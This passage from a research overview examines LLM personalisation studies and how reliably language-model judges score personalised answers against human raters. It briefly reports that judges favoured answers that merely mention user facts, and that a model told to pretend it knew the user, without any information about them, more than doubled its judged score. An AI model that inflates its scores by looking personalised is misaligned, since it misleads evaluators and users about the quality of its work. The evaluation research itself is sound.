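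Singh and colleagues then recruited 50 people, who made some choices and compared answers to 11 new questions. They preferred FSPO's answers to the original model's 68.2% of the time, and to those of a model trained to imitate the synthetic responses 72.3% of the time. This is good evidence that training on synthetic users can produce answers real people like, but weaker evidence of personalisation, because the comparisons did not include the population-only model that had done well in simulation.

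### How reliable automatic judges are

Many of these win rates come from language models acting as judges. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, compared such judges with people. They took facts about real chatbot users, kept those that human raters considered relevant to a new prompt, and had five language models answer it with and without those facts. Three raters judged 54.6% of the personalised answers to be no better than the generic ones. All the automatic judges gave higher ratings than the people did.

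The best judge's ratings had a correlation of about 0.37 with the human ratings, and reward models trained on the human ratings reached only about 0.3. Part of the shortfall comes from disagreement between the raters, whose ratings had an average correlation of 0.325 with each other. By the standard correction for unreliable ratings, a perfect judge would reach only about 0.77 against the average of three such raters, about twice the best judge's correlation.

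Some model judges seem to mistake visible personalisation for useful personalisation. Several open-weight models gave higher ratings to answers that mentioned a fact about the user, as in "Given your interest in machine learning". Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated such answers lower, and human raters were indifferent to the mentions. When Spohn and colleagues told a model to act as if it knew the user well, without giving it any information about them, a judge's rating of its personalisation more than doubled.

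Automatic judges can also miss a lack of personalisation. In *PersEvalBench* (2026), two people each identified 94.4% of the answers that failed to use relevant information about the user, while the strongest automatic judge identified 63.9%.

*Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026) reports a much better result, with its judge agreeing with the majority of human raters in 90% of 419 comparisons. The judge compared answers from models before and after fine-tuning, so many of the differences may have been obvious. Zhang and colleagues instead compared answers by the same model with and without facts about the user. A judge may therefore be good enough to detect a large improvement but not to rank two similar methods.

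The human raters in both studies were also judging on behalf of other people. Nine computer science graduate students made the 419 comparisons using other people's profiles, and Zhang and colleagues' raters had never met the users whose facts they read. Even perfect agreement with these raters would not show whether the users themselves prefer the answers.
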